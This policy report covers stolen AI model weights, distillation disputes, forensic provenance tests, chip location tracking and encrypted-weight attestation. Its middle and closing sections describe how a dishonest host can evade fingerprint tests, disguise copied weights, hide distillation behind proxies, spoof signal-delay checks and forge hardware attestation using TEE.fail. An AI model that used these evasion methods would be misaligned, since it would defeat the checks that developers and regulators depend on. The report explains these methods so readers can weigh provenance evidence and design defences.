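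Courts can order the startup to stop. In exceptional cases where an injunction would be unfair, US federal law lets a court allow continued use in return for a reasonable royalty, for no longer than it could have banned the use. A startup whose service was already running in hospitals might ask for this. EU law has a similar rule for people who acted in good faith, if stopping them would cause disproportionate harm and payment would compensate the owner adequately. The EU directive also covers "infringing goods" that benefit significantly from a stolen secret. A model built from stolen weights could count as one if a court accepted that a file is a good.

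In *Motorola v. Hytera* (2024), a US appeals court held that the federal trade-secret statute can cover sales abroad if an act furthering the misappropriation took place in the United States. Copying files from a server in California would probably count as such an act, but collecting damages from a company with no American assets could still be difficult.

The main weakness of a trade-secret claim is that it depends on the weights staying secret. If the intruder posts them online and thousands of people download them, they are no longer secret, and someone who finds the file a year later may owe the developer nothing under trade-secret law. The developer can still pursue the leaker, and perhaps people who downloaded the file knowing where it came from. In January 2024, a model called "miqu" appeared on Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models. The chief executive of the French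 company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a version of one of its older models, and Mistral half-jokingly asked for attribution.

### Models trained on another model's answers

A company can also reproduce some of a closed model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the technique "is not inherently nefarious". Google, for example, distils its small Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Some companies also sell distillation tools, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

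Disputes arise when a developer trains a model on the output of another company's model. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*, a Reuters report of November 2026, notes that OpenAI restricts using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and that Anthropic restricts training competing systems without permission. Mitchell (2024), in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, records that in July 2024 Meta dropped a similar ban on using Llama to improve other large language models. Meta now asks developers to include "Llama" in the names of those models.

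OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had some evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models. Anthropic made similar allegations in February 2026, citing about 24,000 fake accounts and 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Huxiu's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), a Chinese account of the US response. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that by November Anthropic was claiming nearly 200 million exchanges.

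In September three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, supported the companies. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). They also described proxies called "transfer stations" that hide where requests come from.

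In the advisory, the agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, so neither can have helped to train the original R1, which came out in January 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later updates.

The agencies also say Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it released on 16 July 2026. Because of the Commerce Department's order, Fable 5 had been publicly available for less than three weeks in total by then, which is enough time to collect answers for the final stages of training but not to build a model from the start. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Moonshot attributes K3's gains to its architecture and denies that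 they came from distillation.

Even a developer that proved another model was trained on its model's answers would have limited remedies. It could close the accounts used to collect the answers and sue for breach of contract, but someone who buys the answers from a third party hasn't agreed to its terms. Copyright helps little because the new model doesn't contain the original's weights, and OpenAI's terms, for example, have assigned customers any rights OpenAI has in the answers.

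Trade-secret law offers developers more protection, although US law expressly allows reverse engineering. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a bot to collect insurance quotes in bulk from a website could be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A developer could argue the same about millions of questions sent to its model through fake accounts, especially because the statute lists misrepresentation among improper means. According to Huxiu, the hard part is proving that the collected answers produced the rival model's abilities.

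### Whether a government can bar the resulting model

Reuters, in the Straits Times report, says distillation "is not illegal". The US government can still penalise a company that does it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July 2026 that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" when distillation crossed into intellectual property theft. *AI Distillation Attacks*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, also suggests using the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which provides for sanctions over serious trade-secret theft. According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026), the government had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation by mid-October. A listing would not stop anyone from downloading the company's model.

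Two bills would go further against the companies. The U.S. House's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* would have officials identify foreign companies behind "model extraction attacks" and consider listing and sanctioning them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 in April. The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (BLADE Act) would make both penalties mandatory unless the President certified that a waiver was in the national interest.

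Both bills count extracting a closed model's capabilities as an attack if it breaches terms that specifically prohibit training on the model's outputs. Whether someone faces sanctions would therefore depend partly on a private company's terms of service. The Senate text also reaches beyond China and Russia, since a "person of concern" includes any foreign person conducting such an attack. A Canadian laboratory that trained a small model on a few thousand GPT answers, against OpenAI's terms, could be covered. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the House bill's aim but wants changes so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research.

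Neither definition covers open models. The advisory's list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published as open weights, so training on that model's answers would not count as an attack.

Neither bill has a clause banning the resulting model. The Senate bill would block a sanctioned company's property when it is in the United States or in an American's hands, which could stop Americans from paying the company for hosted access. It is unclear whether the bill would cover weights that an American had already downloaded for free. The sanctioned company may no longer have a property interest in that copy, and the sanctions statute behind the bill limits the President's power over "informational materials", which a user might argue includes a published model. A company in Germany running the same weights would be unaffected unless it had American business to protect.

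Other powers are poorly suited to digital files. The US International Trade Commission can exclude imports made with stolen trade secrets, and in 2011 an appeals court upheld its exclusion of railway wheels from China on that ground. In 2015 the same court held, in *ClearCorrect v. ITC*, that the commission's power covers physical articles but not digital data sent from abroad.

The Commerce Department could probably do more under its rules on technology from foreign adversaries, which let it prohibit transactions in the United States that pose an undue national security risk. It would have to show that the model is dangerous, not how the developer trained it. In 2024 it used these rules to ban the sale and updating of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, but it did not penalise people who kept using existing copies. Antivirus software quickly loses its value without updates,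 but downloaded weights keep working equally well.

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. Lawmakers had circulated language from the BLADE Act for the annual defence bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China* that the three measures congressional leaders had cleared for inclusion by 4 December all concerned chips and chip-making equipment. The final text was still to come.

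## Proving that a model or chip was obtained unlawfully

The strength of evidence needed to link a chip or a copy of a model to a breach depends on the action the accuser takes. BIS needs reasonable cause to restrict a company, while a prosecutor must prove a case to a jury beyond reasonable doubt.

### What an accuser has to show

To stop the Boston startup that unknowingly bought stolen weights and built a transcription service on them, the developer must show that the service runs on the developer's model, that the copy came from a thief, and that the startup now has reason to know this. Technical tests help mainly with the first point. Even if the startup's weights are identical to the developer's, the copy may have come from a customer whose licence allowed resale. The developer must rely on contracts, payment records and server logs to show that it was stolen.

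A serial number can show that a server in Shenzhen is the one a dealer sold to a Malaysian company, but investigators need the paperwork to show who lied about the buyer.

American law sets a different standard for each kind of action:

| Action | Who decides | What they must find |
|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter | BIS | An unacceptable risk; no hearing and no set standard of proof |
| Entity List | A committee of several departments | Reasonable cause to believe, from "specific and articulable facts", that the company acts against US interests |
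| Temporary denial order | A senior BIS official | That the order is needed to prevent an imminent violation |
| Contested fine or denial order | An administrative law judge, then a senior Commerce official | That the violation is more likely than not |
| Preliminary injunction | A federal judge | That the claimant will probably win and would otherwise suffer harm money can't repair |
| Final civil judgment | A judge or jury | That the claim is more likely true than not |
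| Criminal conviction | A jury | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt |

A low standard is easier to defend when the government can quickly reverse a mistake. It is harder to defend for the Entity List, because the committee adds a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove it. An order that shuts down a transcription service in hospitals would also be hard to undo, so fairness seems to require at least the civil standard and a chance for the startup to challenge the evidence before the order takes effect.

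In a civil case, a judge can also order the startup to give its weights to an independent expert under a confidentiality order. If the startup deliberately deletes them instead, the judge can tell the jury to presume that they would have hurt its case. A criminal defendant has more protection, since an American jury may not treat silence as a sign of guilt. In both civil and criminal cases, federal judges consider the known or potential error rate of an expert's test when deciding whether to admit it.

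### Comparing two weight files

An expert who has both files can start by comparing their cryptographic hashes, which are short strings computed from each file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and different files practically never do. But changing a single weight changes the whole hash, so this check no longer works after an hour of fine-tuning.

The expert would then compare the models' weights. Training starts from random values, so models that different teams trained separately show almost no correlation between weights in the same positions, even when they share a design and give similar answers. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a fine-tuned copy remains clearly close to the original. A thief could disguise the copy by reordering its internal units, which changes the positions of the weights but not the model's answers. The expert can often reverse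 this by searching for the order that best matches the original.

In June 2024, users accused a small American team of presenting MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from the Chinese company ModelBest and Tsinghua University, as its own work under the name Llama3-V. The two models had nearly the same structure and code. ModelBest also reported that Llama3-V could read characters on ancient bamboo slips, which MiniCPM had learned from unpublished scans that ModelBest's researchers had labelled. The models made the same mistakes. Two of the developers apologised, and the team withdrew the model. Shared mistakes are persuasive evidence of copying because a character can be misread in many ways, and models built by separate teams rarely make the same errors.

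Models of different shapes are harder to compare because their weights can't be matched one to one. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. The group measured how widely the weights varied in each layer and reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two models. Huawei denied building on another company's model, and critics replied that the same measure gave high correlations for other pairs of models with no known connection. The method reduces billions of weights to a few dozen numbers, so a correlation of 0.927 is weak evidence until someone shows how often unrelated models score as high.

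### Secret prompts planted in advance

The developer usually can't inspect the suspect's model file and can only send questions to the suspect's service. A developer that planned ahead will have trained its model to give set answers to secret prompts, such as replying "heliotrope" to a particular string of nonsense words. It can then send those prompts to the service and count how many of the expected answers come back.

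Developers want to plant many of these fingerprints because fine-tuning can erase some of them, and because every test reveals a prompt to the service's operator, who can block it next time. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) planted 24,576 fingerprints in a Llama model with eight billion weights without noticeably reducing its performance on standard tests. They chose answers that were plausible but unlikely outputs for the original model, and found that the fingerprints persisted after ordinary further training.

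An operator who expects a fingerprint test may be able to evade it. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery and colleagues attacked ten recent fingerprinting schemes as a dishonest host could, and evaded all ten while keeping the model useful to its customers. A test that finds no match is therefore weak evidence of innocence, although a match can still be strong evidence of copying.

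Suppose the developer sends the Boston startup 10 secret prompts and gets 8 of the expected answers. Perhaps fine-tuning erased the other two. Tests on unrelated models suggest that each has a 1 per cent chance of giving the expected answer to any one prompt. There are 45 ways to choose 8 prompts out of 10, so if the prompts are independent, the chance of exactly 8 accidental matches is

45 × 0.01⁸ × 0.99² ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁵

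or about 4 in 10¹⁵. Nine or ten matches are so much less likely that including them barely changes the figure.

The calculation depends on the 1 per cent estimate. If the true rate were 10 per cent, the chance of at least 8 matches would be about 4 in 10 million, roughly 85 million times higher than at 1 per cent. To show with reasonable confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 per cent, the developer would need about 300 trials on unrelated models with no matches.

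A bigger problem is that the matches may not be independent. The ten prompts may all look alike, so that a model with one odd habit, such as answering every string of nonsense with the name of a flower, gets several right together. Somebody may also have posted the list online, and a later model could have learned all ten answers from it. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an unrelated model has some such flaw, and that a flawed model gives each expected answer 90 per cent of the time. A flawed model would then get at least 8 matches about 93 per cent of the time, and the chance of a false match from an unrelated model would be about 1 in 1,100. Nearly all of that risk comes from the flaw, so the tiny number from the first calculation no longer matters.

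The developer can reduce that risk by using varied prompts and testing them on many models not derived from its own, especially those with the same ancestor or training data. It should also deposit a hash of the prompts and answers with a third party before the suspect model appears. Otherwise the startup could claim that the developer chose the prompts afterward, from questions on which the two models happened to agree.

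Even if the figure of 4 in 10¹⁵ is reliable, it is only the chance that an unrelated model would pass by accident. The probability that the startup is innocent also depends on whether it had a lawful way to get the model.

### Testing derivation from answers alone

Developers that planted no identifying mark in their model can still look for similarities left by ordinary training. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) relies on the observation that fine-tuning changes a model only to a limited extent. The tester sends the same prompts to the suspect model and its alleged parent and counts how often their outputs agree. Because unrelated models sometimes agree too, the tester also compares the suspect with a set of control models and checks whether the alleged parent matches it significantly more often than the closest-matching control does.

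In experiments on more than 600 models, a test for whether one model was derived from another found 80 to 90 per cent of the true derivatives, and 90 to 95 per cent of the models it labelled as derived were correctly labelled. The models had at most four billion weights, far fewer than the largest commercial ones. Such a result could help to meet the civil standard of proof alongside other evidence, but one wrong accusation in every ten or twenty would leave reasonable doubt in a criminal trial.

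A larger share of the flagged models would be false alarms if a developer used the test to search for suspects. If it scanned 10,000 hosted models and only 20 were derived from its own, a test with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 100 models and correctly flag at most 20. The test is much more useful when a payment record or a former employee has already pointed to one company.

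The choice of controls can cause errors too. Two models may agree because their developers trained on the same web pages, and if the control set lacks such models, this agreement can look like copying. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) avoids this problem by using the order in which the original model saw its training examples. Later examples partly overwrite the traces of earlier ones, so a model tends to memorize the later ones slightly better. If the developer shuffled its data at random, there is no reason to expect the same pattern in an unrelated model, even one trained on identical documents.

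The experiments covered more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 billion to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the probability of such a strong pattern arising by chance was about 1 in 100 million or less. That is a much firmer basis for expert evidence than a comparison with whichever control models the developer chose. However, the developer must have kept a record of its exact training order, and the test needs the probabilities the suspect model assigns to the training text, which many services don't reveal. A variant works from a few hundred tokens (words or word fragments) of the suspect model's text, but the developer has to repeat the last part of its training run on reshuffled data.

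*Stemma* (2026) addresses the common case in which the suspect service returns only text. The tester has full access to the source model and uses its internal scores to design the questions. The method assumes that the operator may know how the test works but not which questions it uses, and that nobody has altered the service to detect or filter them. A company that had knowingly stolen a model would have strong reason to make such changes, so the test is better suited to finding careless licence breaches than deliberate theft.

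Distillation complicates all of these results, because a distilled model may copy some of the original's behavior without containing any of its weights. The training-order test, for example, checks only whether two models are independent, and a distilled model may not be independent of the original. A developer that relied on such a result to claim that somebody had stolen its weights could therefore be wrong, even if the two models were related.

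### Serial numbers and inspections

Each of Nvidia's data-centre chips has a serial number and a secret cryptographic key, which the chip can use to sign messages and so prove that it sent them. The key is very difficult to copy to another chip, unlike a label, which is easy to move from one server to another.

The US Export Administration Regulations require exporters to keep records of their shipments for five years. An investigator who finds a smuggled server can trace its serial number through the manufacturer to the first buyer, but often no further. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling, says that smugglers typically import chips legally into a third country such as Malaysia through a distributor or shell company, then relabel them and send them to China. The shell company may no longer exist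 by the time investigators look for it.

A registry that recorded every resale would extend the record of a chip's ownership. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recommend that governments track chips this way, as they do the materials for nuclear weapons. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers such a registry achievable in the near term, partly because few factories make advanced chips. But it would depend on resellers reporting honestly, and a company that forged an end-user statement could also forge a registry entry.

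Inspectors can check the records by visiting the data centre and reading the chips' serial numbers. Ansari rates this as already practical but too labour-intensive for continuous monitoring. A visit shows whether the chips are there that day, but not where missing chips went or who took them. Insiders may know more, and in May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to pay people who report illegal exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office.

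### Locating a chip by signal delay

Between visits, a landmark server, which is a computer at a known place, can check roughly where a chip is. The server sends the chip an unpredictable message over the internet. The chip signs the message with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be.

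If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way. Light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km.

If a chip should be in southern Malaysia, the landmark could be in neighbouring Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a signal at the speed of light would need over 17 milliseconds for the round trip. A correctly signed reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out Shenzhen. The same reply to a landmark in Hanoi would be much less useful, since the Chinese city of Nanning is only about 300 km away. Other landmarks can narrow the area, because the chip must lie within the circle that each reply time sets around its landmark.

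A slow reply proves little, because the chip may be far away or the network may be congested. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) cites earlier findings that the network close to a user's machine adds about 5 milliseconds, which could be half of the 10 milliseconds in the example. An inspector can't safely subtract this delay, because a smuggler with a private line might avoid it.

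Experiments show both strengths and gaps:

- *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) reports about 200 trials with ordinary servers, half of which claimed a false location. The method accepted none of the false claims and rejected 2.4 per cent of the true ones.
- *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested a rented AI chip against its real location and 11 false ones around the world. The delays were consistent with the real site and ruled out 9 of the false ones, but left 2 possible.

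A test with no false acceptances in about 100 attempts could still have a true false-acceptance rate of up to 3 per cent. A false-rejection rate of 2.4 per cent would raise 2,400 false alarms among 100,000 chips. The alarms would probably cluster in data centres with poor connections, so repeating the test might not remove them.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to cheat a location check. Someone could use a faster private connection to make a distant chip appear closer, or attack the landmark's clock. The most damaging attack would be to extract a chip's secret key and load it onto another device in the approved location, which could then answer checks on behalf of a chip in China. Some secure data centres also keep their machines off the internet, so their chips could not reply.

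A regulator could treat every missing or slow reply as a sign of smuggling. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that assuming the worst may be reasonable when the delay can't rule out that the chip is in a restricted place. It makes sense to send an inspector on that basis, but treating a missing or slow reply as proof of a violation would be unfair, because a broken cable can also cause one.

Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that smugglers can route location checks through proxies. This objection is strong against checks based on internet addresses but weak against delay measurements, because a detour slows the reply. He also objects that a chip in Singapore might serve either an American company or a Chinese one, which is harder to answer because the chip's location is the same in both cases. Location checks therefore help against smuggled chips but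 do almost nothing to stop a data centre from renting lawful chips to a barred customer.

### Location software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can provide evidence of where a chip is. Nvidia introduced it in December 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor their own chips, and made it generally available for free in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). Customers install the program themselves. It collects data such as temperature, power use and network delay, which the chip signs before the program sends them to Nvidia, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), a Vietnamese account of a report in The Register. Nvidia and BIS can then compare the chip's apparent location with the site named in its export licence.

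On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies that specialise in AI computing to use the chip-tracking software. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Those chips are a small fraction of the data-centre chips Nvidia has sold, and a smuggler has no reason to install the software. It would be most useful for detecting when a chip stops reporting.

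Estimates of its accuracy vary. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* relays a Reuters report that it is about as precise as internet-based location services. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports mandatory checks, claims that delay measurements can place a chip within about 50 miles. This may be possible where landmarks are close and connections are good, but the experiments above don't show that it is possible for data centres in general.

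Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would make location checks compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, later said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. But the November announcement makes it hard for the company to argue that tracking can't work at all.

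The bill may require less than its supporters suggest. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) would let a company comply through signal-delay checks, periodic on-site audits, or certificates from an American company that it still controlled the chips. Eastland describes the version that congressional leaders cleared in early December 2026 in similarly broad terms, as requiring "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. Congress still had to pass that version as part of the annual defence bill. Unlike a chip's signed reply, a certificate depends on the honesty of the company that signs it.

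The bill would let the government find a diverted chip but not switch it off. CAIS Action Fund quotes a clause that rules out requiring any mechanism that could hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch". According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would propose a stricter law next year requiring advanced chips to verify a licence before going online.

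## How a supplier keeps control of software it has handed over

Foster's proposal would control AI chips with a method that software companies have used for decades. A supplier hands over a program or machine but keeps something the user needs to continue running it, such as a server, a decryption key or the next update. Even a user who owns the hardware, has every file and has paid in full can still depend on the supplier.

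### What the supplier keeps

| Arrangement | What the user has | What the supplier keeps | What the user loses if the supplier refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | An account | The program, the weights and the servers | Everything at once, often including stored data |
| Encrypted weights | An unreadable file and a machine to run it on | The decryption key | The model, when the current key expires or the machine restarts |
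| Licence server | A readable program that checks for a licence | The power to issue licences | The program, unless the user removes the check |
| Installed copy with support | A working program | Updates, technical help and new licence keys | Fixes and changes, while the program keeps running |
| Plain copy | A readable file with no checks | Nothing technical | Nothing |

A licence server is a computer that grants permission to run a program. An engineering firm might install a design program on 100 computers but pay for only 20 licences. Each time an employee opens the program, it requests a licence from the server, and the twenty-first person has to wait. The server is often in the customer's building, and the supplier controls it through a signed licence file with an expiry date. Microsoft offers large organisations a similar system for Windows, in which each computer must contact the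 organisation's own activation server at least once every 180 days. Nvidia uses licence servers for the software that lets several virtual machines share one of its chips, and the software slows the chip down if it can't get a licence.

A licence check is fairly easy to defeat, because the program that contains it is stored in readable form on the customer's computer. A skilled programmer can find the instructions that check for a licence and remove them. The check is weaker still for AI models, because several free programs can run the common kinds of model, and a user could load the weights into one of those instead of the developer's software. Encrypting the weights prevents this, since no program can use them without the key.

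### The tractors taken from Melitopol

In spring 2022, Russian troops occupying the Ukrainian city of Melitopol took 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from Agrotek, a John Deere dealer. According to a CNN report carried by CTV News, a contact in the city said the thieves drove some of the harvesters more than 700 miles to Chechnya but could not turn them on, because someone had locked them remotely. The owners had tracked the machines by GPS as far as the village of Zakhan Yurt.

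The dealer presumably still owned the machines, since they were its stock and theft does not transfer ownership. It is less certain who locked them. The trade magazine Farm Equipment credits Agrotek, but The Drive's *John Deere tractors stolen by Russia in Ukraine remotely disabled* (2022) points out that the original reports did not name anyone. CNN relied on one unnamed contact for most of the story. Its account has some support from the Swedish manufacturer Väderstad, whose equipment Agrotek had also reported stolen, and which said the machines had been locked remotely, according to DW's *How farm vehicles stolen by Russia were remotely disabled* (2022).

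The owner didn't need a court order or a government's permission to disable its own stolen property, because doing so wronged no one. The machines were last reported at a farm near Grozny. The contact believed that the thieves had found consultants in Russia to get around the lock, and that they could make some money from spare parts anyway.

The manufacturer of smuggled AI chips usually no longer owns them, because it sold them, often to a real distributor who paid the full price. Disabling them remotely would interfere with somebody else's property, so the manufacturer would want a term in the sales contract or a legal order to rely on.

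### Microsoft, SAP and an Indian refinery

Nayara Energy runs India's third-biggest refinery, and the Russian state oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 per cent of it. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and within days Microsoft cut off the company's email and cloud services. According to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025), Nayara owned its data and held what it called "fully paid-up licences", but the data was on Microsoft's servers. Nayara turned to the Indian firm Rediff so that its staff could write to each other.

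Microsoft reportedly acted to comply with the EU sanctions. Nayara argued that neither Indian law nor the contract allowed the suspension, and asked the Delhi High Court for urgent relief while the two sides went to arbitration. The court issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July, and Microsoft had restored the services by 30 July. The judge let Nayara withdraw its petition and left it free to return if the problem recurred (Thyagarajan, *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*). Nayara said the court had disposed of the case in its favour (WorldECR, 2025), but the judge never decided whether Microsoft was entitled to suspend the services. Microsoft said it was discussing "service continuity" for Nayara with the EU (Hydrocarbon Processing, *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy*, 2025).

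The German software company SAP had less control over the same refinery. Nayara had used SAP's business software since 2017. On 24 July 2025 SAP's Indian subsidiary blocked Nayara's access to the support portal, patches, technical help and new licence keys. The installed programs evidently kept working, because Nayara complained about changes and repairs it could no longer make, such as installing updates for India's new sales tax rules. That dispute lasted almost fourteen months before a judge ordered anything, whereas Nayara had moved to another email provider within days of losing its email.

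On 21 September 2026 the Delhi High Court ordered SAP India to resume support for Nayara Energy until trial. Mint's *What the Nayara vs SAP ruling means for Indian contracts* explains that the judge treated the agreements as contracts between two Indian companies under Indian law, and held that SAP would have to prove at trial how the EU sanctions affected them. SAP argued that its German parent could face criminal proceedings, but the judge replied that the order bound only the Indian company. Business Today's *Nayara Energy gets interim court relief* reports that he also found no term in SAP's order forms allowing it to end the service because of foreign sanctions, and thought it "highly improbable" that a company with offices around the world could not provide online support from outside the EU.

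SAP appealed, according to Mint's *SAP India challenges order to restore software services to Nayara Energy*. In November the appeal judges declined to suspend the order and set the next hearing for 11 January 2027, the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala reported. The ruling is therefore provisional. Its suggestion about offices outside the EU is its least convincing part, since EU sanctions also bind European companies when they act abroad.

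A developer that sent encrypted weights to a foreign customer could end up in SAP's position. A court in the customer's country might order it to release the decryption key when its own government had forbidden that. An order against a local subsidiary would help the customer only if the subsidiary could get the key.

### Encrypted weights on an approved machine

Some developers already let customers run closed models on their own premises. Google began offering its Gemini models this way in 2025, on Nvidia servers whose hardware protects the model weights. Suppose a developer makes a similar arrangement with a bank in Frankfurt.

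1. **Encryption.** The developer encrypts the weights with a long random key and sends the bank the result. For a model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each, that is a file of 140 gigabytes. The bank can copy it as often as it likes, but can't read it.
2. **Protected memory.** The bank starts a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside its server. The server's processor encrypts this machine's memory with a key that never leaves the processor, so the bank's own administrators can't read it. The AI chip starts in a matching mode, and the processor and the chip encrypt everything they send each other.
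3. **Measurement.** As the virtual machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads, which will be different if the bank has altered the program.
4. **Remote attestation.** The developer's key server sends the bank a new random number. The processor and the AI chip each produce a report containing the number and their hashes, and sign it with secret keys that only genuine hardware holds. The processor's report also covers a public key that the virtual machine has just created. Because the random number is new each time, the bank can't send an old report again.
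5. **Checking the proof.** The key server confirms that the signatures belong to real Intel or AMD processors and real Nvidia chips, that their makers have not revoked them, and that the hashes match a program the developer has approved. It also checks the developer's own records, for instance whether the bank has paid.
6. **Release.** The key server encrypts the weights' key with the virtual machine's public key, so no other machine can open it. The approved program then decrypts the weights inside the protected memory and loads them onto the chip.
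7. **Renewal.** The developer sets an expiry time, perhaps 24 hours. Before it runs out, the program sends a new proof and receives another day.
8. **Refusal.** If the developer has closed the bank's account, the key server sends nothing. When the time runs out, the program erases the key and the weights from memory, and the bank is left with the encrypted file.

The last step depends on the approved program, because the developer can't erase anything on the bank's server itself. The program also needs a clock that the bank can't turn back. O'Gara and colleagues list protected clocks, and counters that can only go up, among the components such a system would use. If the bank blocked all messages from the developer, a properly written program would still stop at the expiry time.

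Attestation identifies the program but does not show that the program is safe. If the approved version has a fault that lets a user write the weights to disk, its hash will still match. Attestation also does not show who is asking the questions, so the bank could use an approved program on an approved machine to serve a customer barred by export rules. A developer that hosts its own model can at least look for suspicious accounts, but here the questions stay inside the bank. This also makes it harder for the developer to notice somebody collecting answers to train a rival model.

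The arrangement gives power to companies that may have no contract with the bank. If Intel or Nvidia revoked the certificate behind a signature, the key server would reject the machine even if neither the developer nor the bank had any objection to it.

The largest models need many AI chips working together, so the weights also travel between chips. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting those connections, which would protect the weights and help show which chips are working together. Nvidia added this encryption to its Blackwell chips.

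### What the protection costs in speed

Encryption slows the work mainly when data moves between the processor and the AI chip. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek, Copik and colleagues ran language models on Nvidia's H100 chips with the protection on and off. With it on, the chips produced 4 to 8 per cent less text in the same time, and the loss shrank with longer inputs and more simultaneous requests. A bank that needed 100 unprotected chips would need 105 to 109 protected ones to do the same work.

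Protection can slow a chip much more if the chip has to load models repeatedly. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested a single H100 that switched between several models, as a company might if it had more models than chips. The chip handled 45 to 70 per cent more work without protection, so protection cut its output by roughly 31 to 41 per cent. The paper attributes the loss mainly to the extra encryption and decryption each time a model moves onto the chip.

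Speed is therefore a weak reason for a customer that runs one model all day to refuse protection, but a better one for a company that offers dozens of rarely used models from a few chips. Both experiments concern running models, so they provide little evidence of how much protecting the weights would slow a large training run, when thousands of chips exchange data constantly.

### Once a readable copy gets out

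Withholding a decryption key stops only people who need the key to run the model. It does not prevent the use of weights that an intruder copied before encryption, an unencrypted file that a customer received under an earlier contract, or open weights.

A leaked key is just as serious, because everyone who kept the encrypted file could then read it. The developer can't re-encrypt copies it has already sent. It can only use a different key for the next version.

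An operator with physical access to the server can also attack the protection directly. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. For less than $1,000, they built a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic, which they used to recover secret signing keys from Intel machines. An attacker with such a key can sign a false report at step 4 saying that a machine's memory is protected, and the key server will then send the weights' key to a machine that the attacker can read. The researchers also showed that the attack could undermine Nvidia's protection, because the AI chip relies on the processor beside it. Intel and AMD do not promise that their products will prevent physical attacks of this kind.

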